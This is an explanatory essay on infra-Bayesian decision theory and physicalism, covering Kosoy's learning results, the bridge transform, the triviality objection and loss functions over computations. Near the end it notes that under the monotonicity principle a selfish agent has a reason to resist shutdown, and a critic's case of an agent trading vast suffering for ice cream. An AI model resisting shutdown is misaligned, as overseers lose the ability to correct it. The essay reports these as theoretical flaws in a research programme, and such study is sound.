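In counterfactual mugging, Omega flips a fair coin and asks for \$100 on heads. On tails it pays \$1,000,000, but only to an agent that would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth \$499,950 on average. An agent that has seen heads and considers only what can still happen will refuse. An infra-Bayesian agent pays because of the number carried over from the histories it did not enter.

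### What researchers have proved about learning

The earliest of these results concerns prediction alone. Kosoy's 2017 paper fixes a countable collection of incomplete models, which are convex sets of distributions over infinite sequences of observations. She proves that some forecaster has the following property. If the true distribution lies in any model $M$ of the collection, then with probability one

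$$\lim_{n\to\infty} d_n\big(F_n(x_{:n}),\,M_n(x_{:n})\big)=0,$$

where $x_{:n}$ is the first $n$ observations, $F_n$ is the forecast made from them, $M_n$ is a set that covers what $M$ implies about the future given those observations, and $d_n$ is a measure of distance. In the copying example, the forecaster becomes nearly sure that the next copy will be faithful, even if the other bits are uncomputable. They may even depend on the forecasts.

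The proof uses an imaginary prediction market. Each model has gamblers whose bets make money if the model is true and the forecast disagrees with it. The forecaster sets prices so that the gamblers as a group never make a net profit. This limits how much any one of them can win, so the forecast cannot keep disagreeing with a true model. Kosoy obtains the prices from a fixed-point theorem, which shows that they exist but does not give a practical way to compute them. The proof gives no rate of convergence, and the forecaster takes no actions.

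Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, adds actions and a rate. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options, or arms. Here each arm $x$ has its own credal set $h(x)$, which the learner does not know. In each round the learner picks an arm, an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's set, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from it. The reward $r$ is a known function of arm and outcome. Regret over $T$ rounds is

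$$R_T=T\cdot\max_x\min_{P\in h(x)}\mathbb{E}_P[r]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\Big],$$

the shortfall from what a player who knew the credal sets could guarantee. One of her examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. The residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but how they divide them between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. The learner has to discover the total, and the hypotheses leave the division open.

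For hypotheses that constrain the outcome probabilities linearly, her bound has the form

$$\tilde O\Big(Z^2\big(\tfrac{1}{s}+1\big)R\sqrt{WT}\Big),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. $Z$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and $W$ the dimension of the space in which the constraints take their values. $R$ and $s$ describe the geometry of the problem, and $s$ is small when a credal set meets the edge of the space of distributions at a shallow angle. The number of arms does not appear. The average shortfall per round shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so a hundred times as many rounds make it ten times smaller.

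Appel and Kosoy replace the linear constraints with an arbitrary class $\mathcal{H}$ of set-valued models and prove that their algorithm satisfies

$$R_T\le 2T\cdot\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H})+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

The algorithm keeps a running estimate of the world. The estimate's total error is at most $\beta$ and its total overestimate of the reward is at most $\alpha$, each with probability at least $1-\delta$. The coefficient $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ is roughly the regret still possible under the best randomised choice, considering only models that this choice would not distinguish from the estimate. For a finite class of models, another prediction market produces estimates for which $\beta$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of models and $\alpha$ grows with $\sqrt{T}$.

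The upper and lower bounds do not match, but they are enough to determine when regret can grow more slowly than $T^c$ for some $c < 1$. It can if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$ and the estimation errors grow slowly enough, but not if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$. In the linear case, the theorem reduces the factor $Z^2$ to $Z$. It also covers tasks that restart after $H$ steps, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and a set of possible next states and rewards for each move. For these tasks, the regret over $T$ restarts is $\tilde O(H\sqrt{S^3AT})$, while the best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$.

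These algorithms may take far too long to run. Kosoy and Pathak show that a learner can solve a special case of the linear problem in polynomial time with regret $\tilde O(\sqrt{T})$, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. In this case, the arms and outcomes each fill a ball, and the constraints may not come too close to being tangent to the ball of outcomes. They also show that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for them is unlikely.

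All these theorems still assume that at least one hypothesis is true. This assumption is much weaker than before, because a hypothesis can describe the docks correctly and leave the hall light unspecified. If the robot's class includes the hypothesis "one dock is free, the other wastes a unit, and the light may do anything", then low regret in the new sense rules out the policy that failed in the house with the timer. But if every hypothesis is false in some respect, the theorems give no guarantee.

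### Objections

A robot that plans for the worst need not be paralysed by the possibility that its battery explodes within the minute. It assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open, and it has other hypotheses. One of them can put a low upper bound on the probability of an explosion, and the robot can learn that this hypothesis is true. Low regret on every hypothesis also means that the robot's average reward approaches or exceeds the best guarantee that any true hypothesis offers.

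This answers most of the objection but not all of it. Suppose the coin's bias averages 0.45 but drifts between 0.3 and 0.6 in a way that none of the robot's narrower hypotheses captures. Always betting on tails would win 55% of the time, but the robot can keep hedging, win 50% of the time, and have no regret. Kosoy accepts this weaker standard in exchange for weaker assumptions. Appel and Kosoy point out that the usual stricter standard, comparison with the best policy in hindsight, cannot be met for some problems of this type, because the unavoidable regret grows exponentially with episode length.

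A more important problem for value learning is that the utility function that best explains a person's choices depends on the decision rule the observer attributes to her. Suppose the owner thinks heads has probability 0.45, cares equally about winning on either side, and bets on tails. A robot that assumes she reasons from the worst case, with a probability of heads anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, would expect her to hedge. To explain the bet, it has to conclude that she values a win on tails at least 1.5 times as much as a win on heads, since only then is $0.4$ times the value of a tails win at least $0.6$ times the value of a heads win. If the robot then acts on these values, it serves a preference she does not have.

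The opposite assumption distorts values as well. In the Ellsberg experiment, which Kosoy describes, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People usually value a \$100 bet on red as highly as one on black from the same urn, but value both bets less for the unknown urn. No single prior explains this if utility is linear in money, because one of the two bets on an urn always wins, so together they should be worth \$100. A credal set in which the probability of red ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 does explain it, because each bet on the unknown urn is then worth \$40 in the worst case. The robot therefore has to infer how its owner forms beliefs and makes decisions along with what she wants. It can use worst-case reasoning for its own choices without assuming that she does the same.

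The learning theory has been criticised for delivering less than its mathematical apparatus suggests. The post with the two docks calls the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak", but says it is plausible that the theory brings stronger ones closer. The later bandit papers supply explicit rates and, in one case, a fast algorithm. They do not address the post's most serious point, that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what to do when an action might be a trap. In a bandit problem every round offers the same guarantee whatever the learner did before, and in the episodic problems each restart wipes out earlier mistakes, whereas the robot gets no restart if it drives down the stairs.

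A broader doubt is whether theorems about ideal agents will describe the AI systems people build. Napoleon had fairly stable goals and responded to evidence, but a general opposing him would have gained little from knowing whether he was closer to a Bayesian or an infra-Bayesian. Kosoy hopes that engineers will build advanced systems on principles the theory covers, or that a better theory of deep learning will show in what sense trained networks approximate ideal agents, but neither has happened so far.

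## What it means for the universe to run a computation

A credal set lets the robot leave much of the house undescribed, but what it does describe is still a stream of camera frames. Each hypothesis therefore needs a bridge rule to get from the physics of the house to the frames, and another to get from the robot's commands to their physical effects. Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesian physicalism to avoid needing such rules. Its agents hold beliefs about physics together with the outputs of programs, and derive from these which programs, including their own, the universe runs.

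### The observer's privilege

Under a Solomonoff prior over camera frames, a hypothesis's prior probability falls with the length of its bridge rule as well as the length of its physics. Kosoy and Appel think the rule is likely to be longer than the laws of physics. The prior also doesn't favor sensible bridge rules. A rule that reads frames off a clump of dust in space is about as long as one that reads them off the camera, so the robot initially finds it about as plausible that it is the dust as that it is the machine with the camera.

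One reply is that the bridge rule adds at most a small, fixed amount to the robot's total prediction error. If the rule is a thousand bits long, the error bound for Solomonoff's method limits the extra error to a thousand bits over the robot's whole life, and a camera delivers more data than that in a second.

Kosoy and Appel answer that a few extra bits in the description of the environment can greatly increase the time an agent needs to learn when it has to act. Suppose the robot faces a lock with an $n$-digit binary password. The right password earns a reward, and after a wrong one the robot can only try again. The password adds $n$ bits to the description of the environment, but the time needed to learn it is of order $2^n$. For $n=20$ there are 1,048,576 candidates, and the robot needs about half a million attempts on average.

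The example shows that description length does not limit learning time, but it doesn't show that bridge rules are as hard to learn as passwords. A wrong guess rules out only one password, whereas a single camera frame can rule out most bridge rules. Kosoy and Appel's other point is stronger, which is that the error bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Once the robot has eliminated the hypotheses that predict badly, the remaining ones may agree on almost everything it sees and disagree only on a rare occasion when a mistake has serious consequences.

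If a tea towel falls over the robot's camera, one hypothesis is that physics works as usual until every pixel goes black, after which different laws apply. If the condition "every pixel is black" takes 20 extra bits to write in terms of frames, this hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics, and nothing the robot saw before the towel fell is evidence against it. Many similar hypotheses use other simple conditions on frames or different laws afterward. Writing the same hypothesis in terms of particles would require a description of the camera. If that took 10,000 bits, the hypothesis's relative weight would be $2^{-10{,}000}$. Marcus Ogren calls this the problem of privilege in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) and says that solving it was the main motivation for the theory.

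A Cartesian agent also cannot count its own existence as evidence, because it takes that existence for granted and sees no need to explain it. People, by contrast, give the theory of evolution some credit for explaining why there are people, then use it to predict that heavy use of antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria.

The robot could instead describe the world in physical terms and attach a map from physical states to the things it values, such as clean bedrooms. Kosoy and Appel object that this map is another bridge rule. Once a hypothesis contains a short definition of "clean bedroom", adding a law under which gravity weakens when every bedroom is clean makes the hypothesis only slightly more complex. They therefore look for a connection between physics and values that is the same for every hypothesis.

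### Computational universes and physical states

They start by assuming that an agent is uncertain about mathematics as well as about the world. The robot may not know whether 13,872,901,381 is prime, or what its own route planner will output tomorrow, although both answers are already determined.

Let $R$ be a finite set of programs and $\Sigma$ a finite set of possible outputs. A computational universe assigns an output to every program in $R$, and $\Gamma=\Sigma^R$ is the set of all such assignments. Two programs that each output 0 or 1 give four computational universes, 00, 01, 10 and 11. At most one of them is mathematically correct, but the robot has to consider the others until it works out the programs' outputs. Programs that never halt are also assigned outputs, which is harmless because no physical event could contradict them.

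A physicalist hypothesis represents the physical world as a finite set $\Phi$ of physical states, which may be whole histories of the universe. Each hypothesis has its own $\Phi$, which might be described in terms of household objects, atoms or quantum fields. The hypothesis also includes a joint belief $\Theta$ about $\Gamma$ and $\Phi$, which is an ultracontribution on pairs $(y,x)$ of a computational universe $y$ and a physical state $x$. For example, the robot might believe that if a program outputs 1, then the calculator running it displays 1, without assigning a probability to the program's output.

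The remaining ingredient is the set $\alpha$ of computational universes consistent with the physical world. Ogren's example is 7×9. If every member of $\alpha$ gives the answer 63, the universe runs that computation. If one member gives 16 and another 42, nothing physical can depend on the answer, so nobody has entered 7×9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid. A smaller $\alpha$ leaves fewer mathematical possibilities open, so more computations are manifest.

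For the two programs, $\alpha=\{00,01\}$ means that the first is manifest with output 0 and the second is not manifest. If $\alpha$ contains all four universes, neither program is manifest, and if it contains only one, both are manifest. With $\alpha=\{00,11\}$, the physical world depends on whether the outputs match but not on what they are. The theory uses sets of computational universes because a list of running programs could not express this case.

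### The bridge transform

The bridge transform turns $\Theta$ into a belief about triples $(y,\alpha,x)$. Since the actual computational universe must be consistent with the physical world, $y$ always belongs to $\alpha$. Kosoy and Appel write $\mathrm{el}_\Gamma$ for the set of pairs $(y,\alpha)$ that meet this condition. A contribution $\theta$ on the triples belongs to $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ exactly when

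$$\mathrm{supp}\,\theta\subseteq \mathrm{el}_\Gamma\times\Phi$$

and, for every function $s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$,

$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi_{\mathrm{el}_\Gamma\times\Phi}\;(s\times\mathrm{id}_{2^\Gamma\times\Phi})_*\,\theta\;\in\;\Theta.$$

The first condition requires that $\theta$ give weight only to triples in which $y$ belongs to $\alpha$. The second is a test whose steps appear in the formula from right to left. The test first replaces each computational universe $y$ with $s(y)$, leaving $\alpha$ and $x$ unchanged. It then deletes the weight of any triple in which $s(y)$ is not in $\alpha$. Finally, it drops $\alpha$, which leaves a contribution on pairs of a computational universe and a physical state. For every $s$, the result must be something that the robot already considered possible. Informally, if the physical world does not depend on the difference between two computational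 universes, then exchanging one for the other must not produce a combination that $\Theta$ excludes.

Suppose a program computes the remainder when a very large number is divided by 3, and the robot has not worked out the answer. Let $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ be the computational universes in which the remainder is 0, 1 and 2. The hall lamp is wired so that it can light only if the remainder is 0 or 1, but it may also be dark because someone unplugged it. The dark lamp is physical state $A$, which is compatible with $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. The lit lamp is physical state $B$, which is compatible only with $X$ and $Y$. The robot has complete Knightian uncertainty about which of the five compatible pairs of physical state and computational universe is real.

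In the triple $(X,\{X,Z\},B)$, the lamp is lit, the remainder is 0, and the physical world is also consistent with a remainder of 2. Some $s$ sends $X$ to $Z$. Since $Z$ belongs to $\{X,Z\}$, the test keeps the new triple, and forgetting $\alpha$ leaves the pair $(Z,B)$. This pair is impossible, so the original triple fails.

The triple $(X,\{X,Y\},B)$ passes. If $s$ sends $X$ to $Y$, the result is $(Y,B)$, which is allowed. If $s$ sends $X$ to $Z$, the test deletes the triple because $Z$ is not in $\{X,Y\}$. This leaves a contribution with no weight, which belongs to every ultracontribution.

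The same reasoning covers every other case. Under $A$, $\alpha$ may be any subset of $\{X,Y,Z\}$ that contains the actual universe, and under $B$ any subset of $\{X,Y\}$ that contains it. This gives twelve triples for the dark lamp and four for the lit one. The transform consists of all contributions on these sixteen triples. So if the lamp is lit, the physical world must depend on the remainder not being 2, but it need not depend on whether the remainder is 0 or 1.

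Physical evidence can also come in degrees. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a light is green with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.3 if it is 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 on green and 0.1 on red, or 0.4 in total. Kosoy and Appel prove that this overlap is the highest probability the transform allows for the program not being manifest. The overlap would be 1 if the light behaved the same way for both outputs, and 0 if its colour always revealed the output.

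In both examples the transform limits how large $\alpha$ can be but always allows smaller sets, so the robot can be sure that a computation is manifest but never that one is not. Kosoy and Appel accept this because a closer look at the world might reveal small features that depend on further computations. They prove that when a hypothesis moves to a more detailed set of physical states, its implications about manifest computations can become more definite but never contradict the earlier ones. De Blanc's agent had to search for a new translation when it changed its model of physics, whereas a physicalist agent applies the same transform to the new $\Phi$.

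If the robot has several hypotheses, it must transform each one separately and then average the results. Suppose a physical bit always equals a program's output under one hypothesis and always equals the opposite under another. The program is manifest under either hypothesis. But if the robot first mixes the two with equal weight, the bit is 0 or 1 with even odds whatever the output is, so the dependence disappears.

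### How a robot finds itself

The programs in $R$ include the robot's own code. Let $G(h)$ be the computation that runs this code on the history $h$ and returns an action. Kosoy and Appel treat $h$ as a real memory if the universe runs the robot's code on every shorter history that leads up to it. A copy of the robot that remembers $h$ then exists, whatever it is made of. This condition replaces the bridge rule, so no hypothesis incurs a separate complexity penalty for one.

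A hypothesis can contain one copy of the robot, several or none. If it contains none, the robot's choice of policy makes no difference under it, so hypotheses that predict the robot's existence influence its behaviour more. This gives the robot a reason to favour theories that explain its origin. The towel is also no longer special, because a law that depends on the camera going dark must specify the camera, or the computation of the robot seeing black, in a world whose basic vocabulary contains neither. Kosoy and Appel estimate that this lengthens the law's description by roughly the length of the robot's source code.

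As a check, they rewrite ordinary Cartesian environments as physicalist hypotheses and prove that each policy gets the same expected loss as before. The manifest computations are exactly the robot's reactions to the histories that occur. The theorem requires that the environment not depend on what the robot would do in situations that never arise, and that the robot's computer return correct outputs. If someone simulates the robot in an imaginary situation, as Omega might, the expected losses can differ, because a physicalist robot that cares about its own experiences also counts the simulated ones.

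The theorems support the definitions, but they do not show that a physicalist robot learns faster than a Cartesian one. That claim depends on a simplicity prior over physicalist hypotheses, and Kosoy and Appel list how to choose a natural prior as an open problem. They also have no regret bounds for physicalist agents. Four years later, Ogren still called the missing connection to learning theory the biggest gap in the theory.

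The definition of the transform is provisional. Kosoy and Appel justify it mainly by its mathematical properties, which they prove for finite sets. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* notes that allowing every function $s$ seems somewhat unnatural when computational universes have the structure of programs and outputs. Ogren proposes looking for a list of properties that only one transform satisfies.

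### Why a single probability distribution is not enough

One critic of the theory saw no strong reason why an account of simplicity and the observer's place in the world should need infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy answers that with ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform counts almost every program as running.

Suppose a program has possible outputs 0 and 1, and there is a single physical state $x$, which is unrelated to the program. A Bayesian robot gives each output probability 1/2. Its belief contains this distribution and the contributions below it, so no member puts more than 1/2 on either output. Now suppose a contribution $\theta$ in the transform has total weight 1, with some weight $w$ on output 0 with $\alpha=\{0,1\}$, which would mean the program is not manifest. Let $s$ send both outputs to 1. Output 1 keeps the weight 1/2 it already had, and $s$ moves $w$ there too. The total,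 $1/2+w$, exceeds the limit of 1/2 unless $w=0$. The same argument works for output 1, so $\alpha$ contains only the actual output, and the program counts as running even though the physical world has no connection with it.

The "more or less" allows for contributions that leave out part of the probability. In this example, such a contribution can give a weight of up to 1/2 to the program not being manifest. If the robot is certain of the output, as with 2+2, there is no such exception.

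With complete Knightian uncertainty about the output, the belief contains every contribution on the two outputs. The function $s$ can then move weight from one output to the other without leaving the set, so the transform allows the program not to be manifest. The robot needs the same kind of uncertainty about its own future actions, because otherwise it cannot work out what would follow from a policy it is sure not to adopt. This argument shows that the bridge transform needs sets of distributions, but it does not rule out another definition of running a program that works with ordinary probabilities.

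### An application to quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics is a hard test for any theory that begins with a set of physical states, because a quantum system does not have a definite value for every measurable quantity. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* considers a simplified agent, made up of a policy and a memory tape, that interacts with a quantum environment. The agent and its environment evolve together by the standard quantum equations, without interruption by measurement. For each possible measurement of the combined system, the Born rule gives the probabilities of the outcomes. The hypothesis does not specify how the outcomes of different measurements are correlated or which policy the agent follows. The bridge transform turns this hypothesis into a belief about which of the agent's possible histories are manifest.

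In the Copenhagen interpretation, each observation makes the system collapse to a single outcome. The physicalist account does not exactly match this interpretation. The two sometimes give a history different probabilities of not occurring, and in the physicalist account more than one copy of the agent can exist. The physicalist account is therefore a form of the many-worlds interpretation, but one that gives sets of branches a kind of probability.

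The paper proves a looser agreement with the Born rule. The highest probability that the agent's beliefs allow for a set of histories not being manifest is close to 1 when the Born rule makes those histories very unlikely, and close to 0 when it makes them very likely. The highest probability allowed for a set being manifest would be useless here, because it is always 1, since a more detailed physics could always contain another copy of the agent.

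Oddly, the highest probability that a partial history is not manifest can be lower than the highest probability that none of its continuations is manifest, as if some branches stopped. The model also assumes the Born rule, so it does not explain where quantum probabilities come from.

### Does a wall run every program?

An old objection in the philosophy of mind threatens any theory that depends on which computations the universe runs. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states. Suppose the automaton alternates between states P and Q. A rock is in a different physical state each minute, so we can define P as any state the rock was in during the odd minutes and Q as any state it was in during the even minutes. Under these definitions, the rock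 has gone through the automaton's steps. John Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. If they are right, every computation already runs everywhere, so a robot that values certain computations has no reason to act.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that an object implements a program only if it follows the program's steps in the actual run and would also have followed them from other starting states. This condition is still too weak for simple automata without inputs, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached would satisfy it. Chalmers therefore also required that the parts of a complex computational state correspond to separate parts of the object.

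The bridge transform blocks Putnam's construction in a related way. Under an ordinary hypothesis about the house, the molecules in the kitchen wall would move as they do whether the program that computes the remainder returned 0, 1 or 2. $\Theta$ therefore pairs the wall's state with all three outputs, and $\alpha$ may contain all three. Relabelling the wall's states afterwards doesn't change this, because the labels aren't part of $\Theta$. The hall lamp is different because a lit lamp is incompatible with a remainder of 2.

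The two replies rely on different counterfactuals. Chalmers's reply depends on what an object would do if it had started differently, which the laws of physics determine. The bridge transform depends on what the world would be like if a program had a different output. Such an output would contradict arithmetic, and the laws of physics don't determine what would follow, so the hypothesis has to specify it. An opponent could therefore propose a $\Theta$ under which the molecules in the wall would have moved differently if the remainder had been different. This hypothesis agrees with the ordinary one about the true output, so no observation can refute it once the robot knows that output. Only its complexity counts against it, and how much depends on the simplicity prior, which Kosoy and Appel have yet to define. The triviality objection thus becomes a problem about the prior, where there is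 at least some principled reason to prefer the lamp to the wall.

The original transform is also partly compatible with Putnam and Searle's view. It implies that the wall need not be running WordStar, but it never rules out the possibility that it is, because it always allows a smaller $\alpha$.

Kosoy and Appel ask whether there is an objective fact about which computations are manifest. If the robot's hypothesis includes some mathematical fact, the transform treats that fact as manifest, so the answer seems to depend on what the robot believes. They suggest that this dependence may be harmless because the robot is part of the universe. Once it has learned the fact, the physical world contains a record of it, and another agent who knows that the robot reasons well should agree that the fact is manifest. They leave a theorem about such agreement to later work. Value learning would need one,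 because a robot cannot serve its owner's values if the two disagree about which computations are running.

### What the theory asks an agent to accept

The critic quoted above on infra-Bayesianism doubts that physicalist hypotheses are as short as the motivation for them suggests. The equations of physics may be brief, but a hypothesis also has to include beliefs about the outputs of programs and about how those outputs relate to physical states. Kosoy replies that every agent needs beliefs about computations it has not carried out, so these beliefs lengthen the Cartesian agent's hypotheses too, and a bridge rule lengthens them further. This reply works better for the beliefs about programs' outputs than for the beliefs about how those outputs relate to physical states, which a Cartesian agent doesn't need.

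The theory is also difficult to use. A prior over sets of distributions over sets of computational universes is hard to picture, and the critic struggled to calculate even very small examples. Kosoy has suggested that one might simplify the theory by dropping $\Phi$ and defining the prior directly over pairs of a computational universe and a set $\alpha$, keeping only hypotheses that the bridge transform leaves unchanged. She retains $\Phi$ for now because it seems right to measure the simplicity of physical descriptions.

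A philosophical objection remains even if the mathematics works. An agent whose values depend only on manifest computations does not care when or where they happen. It would value a person's ordinary life the same as a set of computers that simulate the moments of that life a thousand years apart, or in the wrong order. The order is not completely free, since computing a moment that includes memories of earlier events may require computing those events first. Some philosophers accept that experience depends only on computation, but many people do not, and the critic is uneasy about building that assumption into a powerful machine on their behalf.

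The critic's most serious objection is that the original transform gives an agent that plans for the worst case no reason to prevent suffering. The transform always allows for more computations to be running, so the agent must assume that any computation it dreads is already running, whatever it does. Offered an ice cream in return for creating a place where people suffer for eons, such an agent would accept, because the ice cream counts in favour of the deal and the suffering cannot count against it. Ogren presents a "conservative" bridge transform under which it can be certain that a program is not running, so an agent can have a reason to keep it from running.

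## Loss functions defined over computations

A physicalist agent would accept that deal because of what its loss function depends on. AIXI's reward is part of its percepts, and an infra-POMDP attaches rewards to the hidden states of one agent's ontology. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* defines the loss function on a domain that contains no actions, observations or physical states, so that an agent can keep its loss function when its physics changes and another agent can adopt it.

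### What the loss can depend on

A loss function $L$ assigns a number to each pair $(y,\alpha)$ in $\mathrm{el}_\Gamma$, the set of pairs in which the computational universe $y$ belongs to the set $\alpha$. $L$ can depend on which computations are manifest, through $\alpha$, and on what programs output, through $y$. Since $y$ also covers programs that nobody runs, $L$ can depend on facts that leave no physical trace. For example, a mathematician may hope that a conjecture is true whether or not anyone ever checks it.

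$\alpha$ contains no information about where a computation runs, on what hardware, or how many times. Suppose the household robot predicts how its owner would take some bad news by running the computation her brain would run. $L$ assigns the simulated distress the same loss as distress in her own head. Harm to simulated people is known as mindcrime, and Ogren argues that physicalist agents avoid it by default. The robot can still predict that she would be upset, because $\alpha$ can contain computational universes in which her exact reaction differs but is always unhappy, and then the full computation is not manifest. Ogren adds that an agent too averse to mindcrime might be unable to learn, and might need an exception for simulations on a single trusted computer.

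Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), contains an earlier version of this idea. Dai represents possible worlds as programs $P_1,P_2,\ldots$ and defines preferences over the vector $\langle E_1,E_2,\ldots\rangle$, where $E_i$ is the execution history of $P_i$, a full record of its run. When the agent receives an input, it estimates what the execution histories would be for each output it could return, then returns the output with the highest expected utility. The agent does not need to work out which copy of itself it is, because its output affects every program that contains its code.

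Dai's framework has no counterpart to $\alpha$. Every program has a mathematical execution history, whether or not anything physical runs it, so the utility function alone has to determine how much each program matters. A physicalist loss function can distinguish programs that the universe runs from programs that it does not.

Kosoy and Appel also differ from Dai in how they evaluate a policy. An updateless agent assumes that its code follows the policy on every input, including inputs that contain false memories. Kosoy and Appel object that no agent can learn under this rule, since learning requires trusting one's memory. A physicalist agent therefore assumes only that its code follows the policy on real memories, in the sense defined above. It keeps the pairs $(y,\alpha)$ consistent with this assumption and scores the policy by the worst expected loss that its beliefs allow on them.

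### Translating older kinds of preference

Most existing theories of value use observations or states of a world, so Kosoy and Appel show how to carry such preferences into the new domain. They start with a selfish agent, which cares only about its own experience. It has a loss $L(d)$ for every complete life $d$, meaning a full sequence of actions and observations up to a fixed final step. The translation is

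$$L_{\mathrm{phys}}(y,\alpha)=\min_{h\in X_{y\alpha}}\ \max_{d\,\sqsupseteq\,h}L(d),$$

where $X_{y\alpha}$ is the set of histories that some copy of the agent experiences, and $d\sqsupseteq h$ means that the life $d$ begins with $h$. The maximum assumes the worst about any part of a life that no copy lives through. The minimum then picks the copy that is best off.

Suppose a selfish robot's life lasts two days, and its loss is 1 for each day its battery is empty. If the battery is full on the first day and empty on the second, the loss is 1. If someone destroys the robot after a first day with a full battery, the loss is also 1, because the second day is counted as the worst case, an empty battery. If there are two copies, one with a full battery on both days and the other with an empty battery on both, the loss is 0, because only the copy with the lower loss counts.

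They also consider an agent that cares about a cellular automaton, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The agent might want as many gliders as possible, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. The agent's original loss function depends on the state of every cell at every time.

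The translation considers finite pieces of such a history. A piece must include everything that could have influenced the cells in it, so a piece that includes one cell at step 3 must also include 9 cells at step 2, 25 at step 1 and 49 at step 0. The universe must also run the computations that lead from the earlier cells to the later ones, and produce the results recorded in the piece. It can run them in any medium, such as on a laptop or with counters on a kitchen floor. For each piece, the agent again assumes the worst about the rest of the grid, and it then takes the best piece.

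The same approach works for hidden rewards, if the universe runs both the agent's code and the rule that changes the hidden states. It might also work for an agent that wants diamonds. Someone has to choose a theory of physics in which to define a diamond, and the agent then looks for computations that simulate that theory with diamonds in it. Classical and quantum definitions might agree in our universe and disagree in others, and Kosoy and Appel regard the choice between them as a matter of definition. They do not know how to handle a theory with random laws. Real carbon follows classical mechanics only approximately, but the translation for cellular automata requires exact outputs, so de Blanc's agent would still have to decide when a quantum world counts as running its old classical model.

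Kosoy and Appel think human preferences are not very different from a preference for diamonds. Most of what people value involves other people, so Kosoy and Appel imagine a loss function that uses the "theory of people" implicit in a human brain. The suggestion is informal, and nobody has written down such a theory or shown how to extract one.

### Why extra computations can never count as bad

Although $L$ can in principle be any function on the domain, the original bridge transform makes many different functions equivalent. Whenever it allows a pair $(y,\alpha)$, it also allows $(y,\alpha')$ for every smaller set $\alpha'$ that still contains $y$. An agent that plans for the worst case will therefore assume whichever of these sets has the highest loss. In effect, it replaces $L$ with

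$$L^{\max}(y,\alpha)=\max\{L(y,\alpha') : y\in\alpha'\subseteq\alpha\}.$$

Kosoy and Appel prove that $L$ and $L^{\max}$ always have the same worst-case expected loss under beliefs that come from the original transform. Enlarging $\alpha$ adds to the sets over which the maximum is taken, so $L^{\max}$ never falls as $\alpha$ grows. A larger $\alpha$ means fewer manifest computations, so the agent behaves as if its loss never rises when more computations are manifest. Kosoy and Appel's monotonicity principle requires $L$ itself to have this property.

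The smallest available set is always $\{y\}$, which means that the universe runs every computation. If $L$ rises whenever more computations run, its maximum is always at $\{y\}$, so $L^{\max}(y,\alpha)=L(y,\{y\})$ for every $\alpha$. Choices about what to run then affect the agent's loss only through the outputs in $y$.

Kosoy illustrates the principle with a selfish agent that has no memory and only two possible experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Let $R$ be the program that computes the agent's decision after it sees red, and $G$ the program for green. The universe can run neither, one or both. The example ignores sets $\alpha$ that link the two programs' outputs. Monotonicity requires that running neither be the worst case and running both be the best. The losses below are illustrative.

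| Programs that run | Loss if both rooms are pleasant | Loss if the green room is painful | Painful case under the original transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Only $R$ | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Only $G$ | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Both | 1 | 6 | 6 |

If both rooms are pleasant, the losses satisfy the principle and the transform leaves them unchanged. If the green room is painful, the agent would rather experience nothing (loss 5) than see only the green room (9), and would rather see only the red room (2) than both (6). The transform removes both preferences. It raises the loss for experiencing nothing to 9, the same as for seeing only the green room, because the agent cannot rule out that $G$ is running somewhere. It also raises the loss for seeing only the red room to 6, the same as for seeing both. Even a tiny payment would then persuade the agent to open the door to the green room. No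 choice of numbers avoids this, because a monotone loss function cannot make an experience worse than no experience.

For a selfish agent, death must be at least as bad as anything else that could happen to it, and an extra copy of itself can never do harm. Kosoy and Appel point out that such an agent has a reason to resist being shut down. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and creating another world can never make things worse, however horrible that world is.

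### Can an agent live with the principle?

People seem to have preferences that violate the principle, since they can imagine worlds that would be worse than no world at all. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel gave four possible responses, listed roughly from most to least plausible.

They thought it most likely that perfect physicalists must obey the principle and that humans are not perfect physicalists. Humans did not need to be perfect physicalists to evolve, and they took centuries to stop treating the human mind as metaphysically special. A theory of human values would then have to describe Cartesian agents who live in a physicalist universe, perhaps by adding predictions about which of several copies "I" will turn out to be. Such a theory might describe people better, but it would reintroduce some of the privilege that physicalism was meant to remove.

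Their second suggestion was that the formalism is wrong. As a repair, they considered keeping only the beliefs under which the fewest computations are manifest, but they expected this to interfere with learning.

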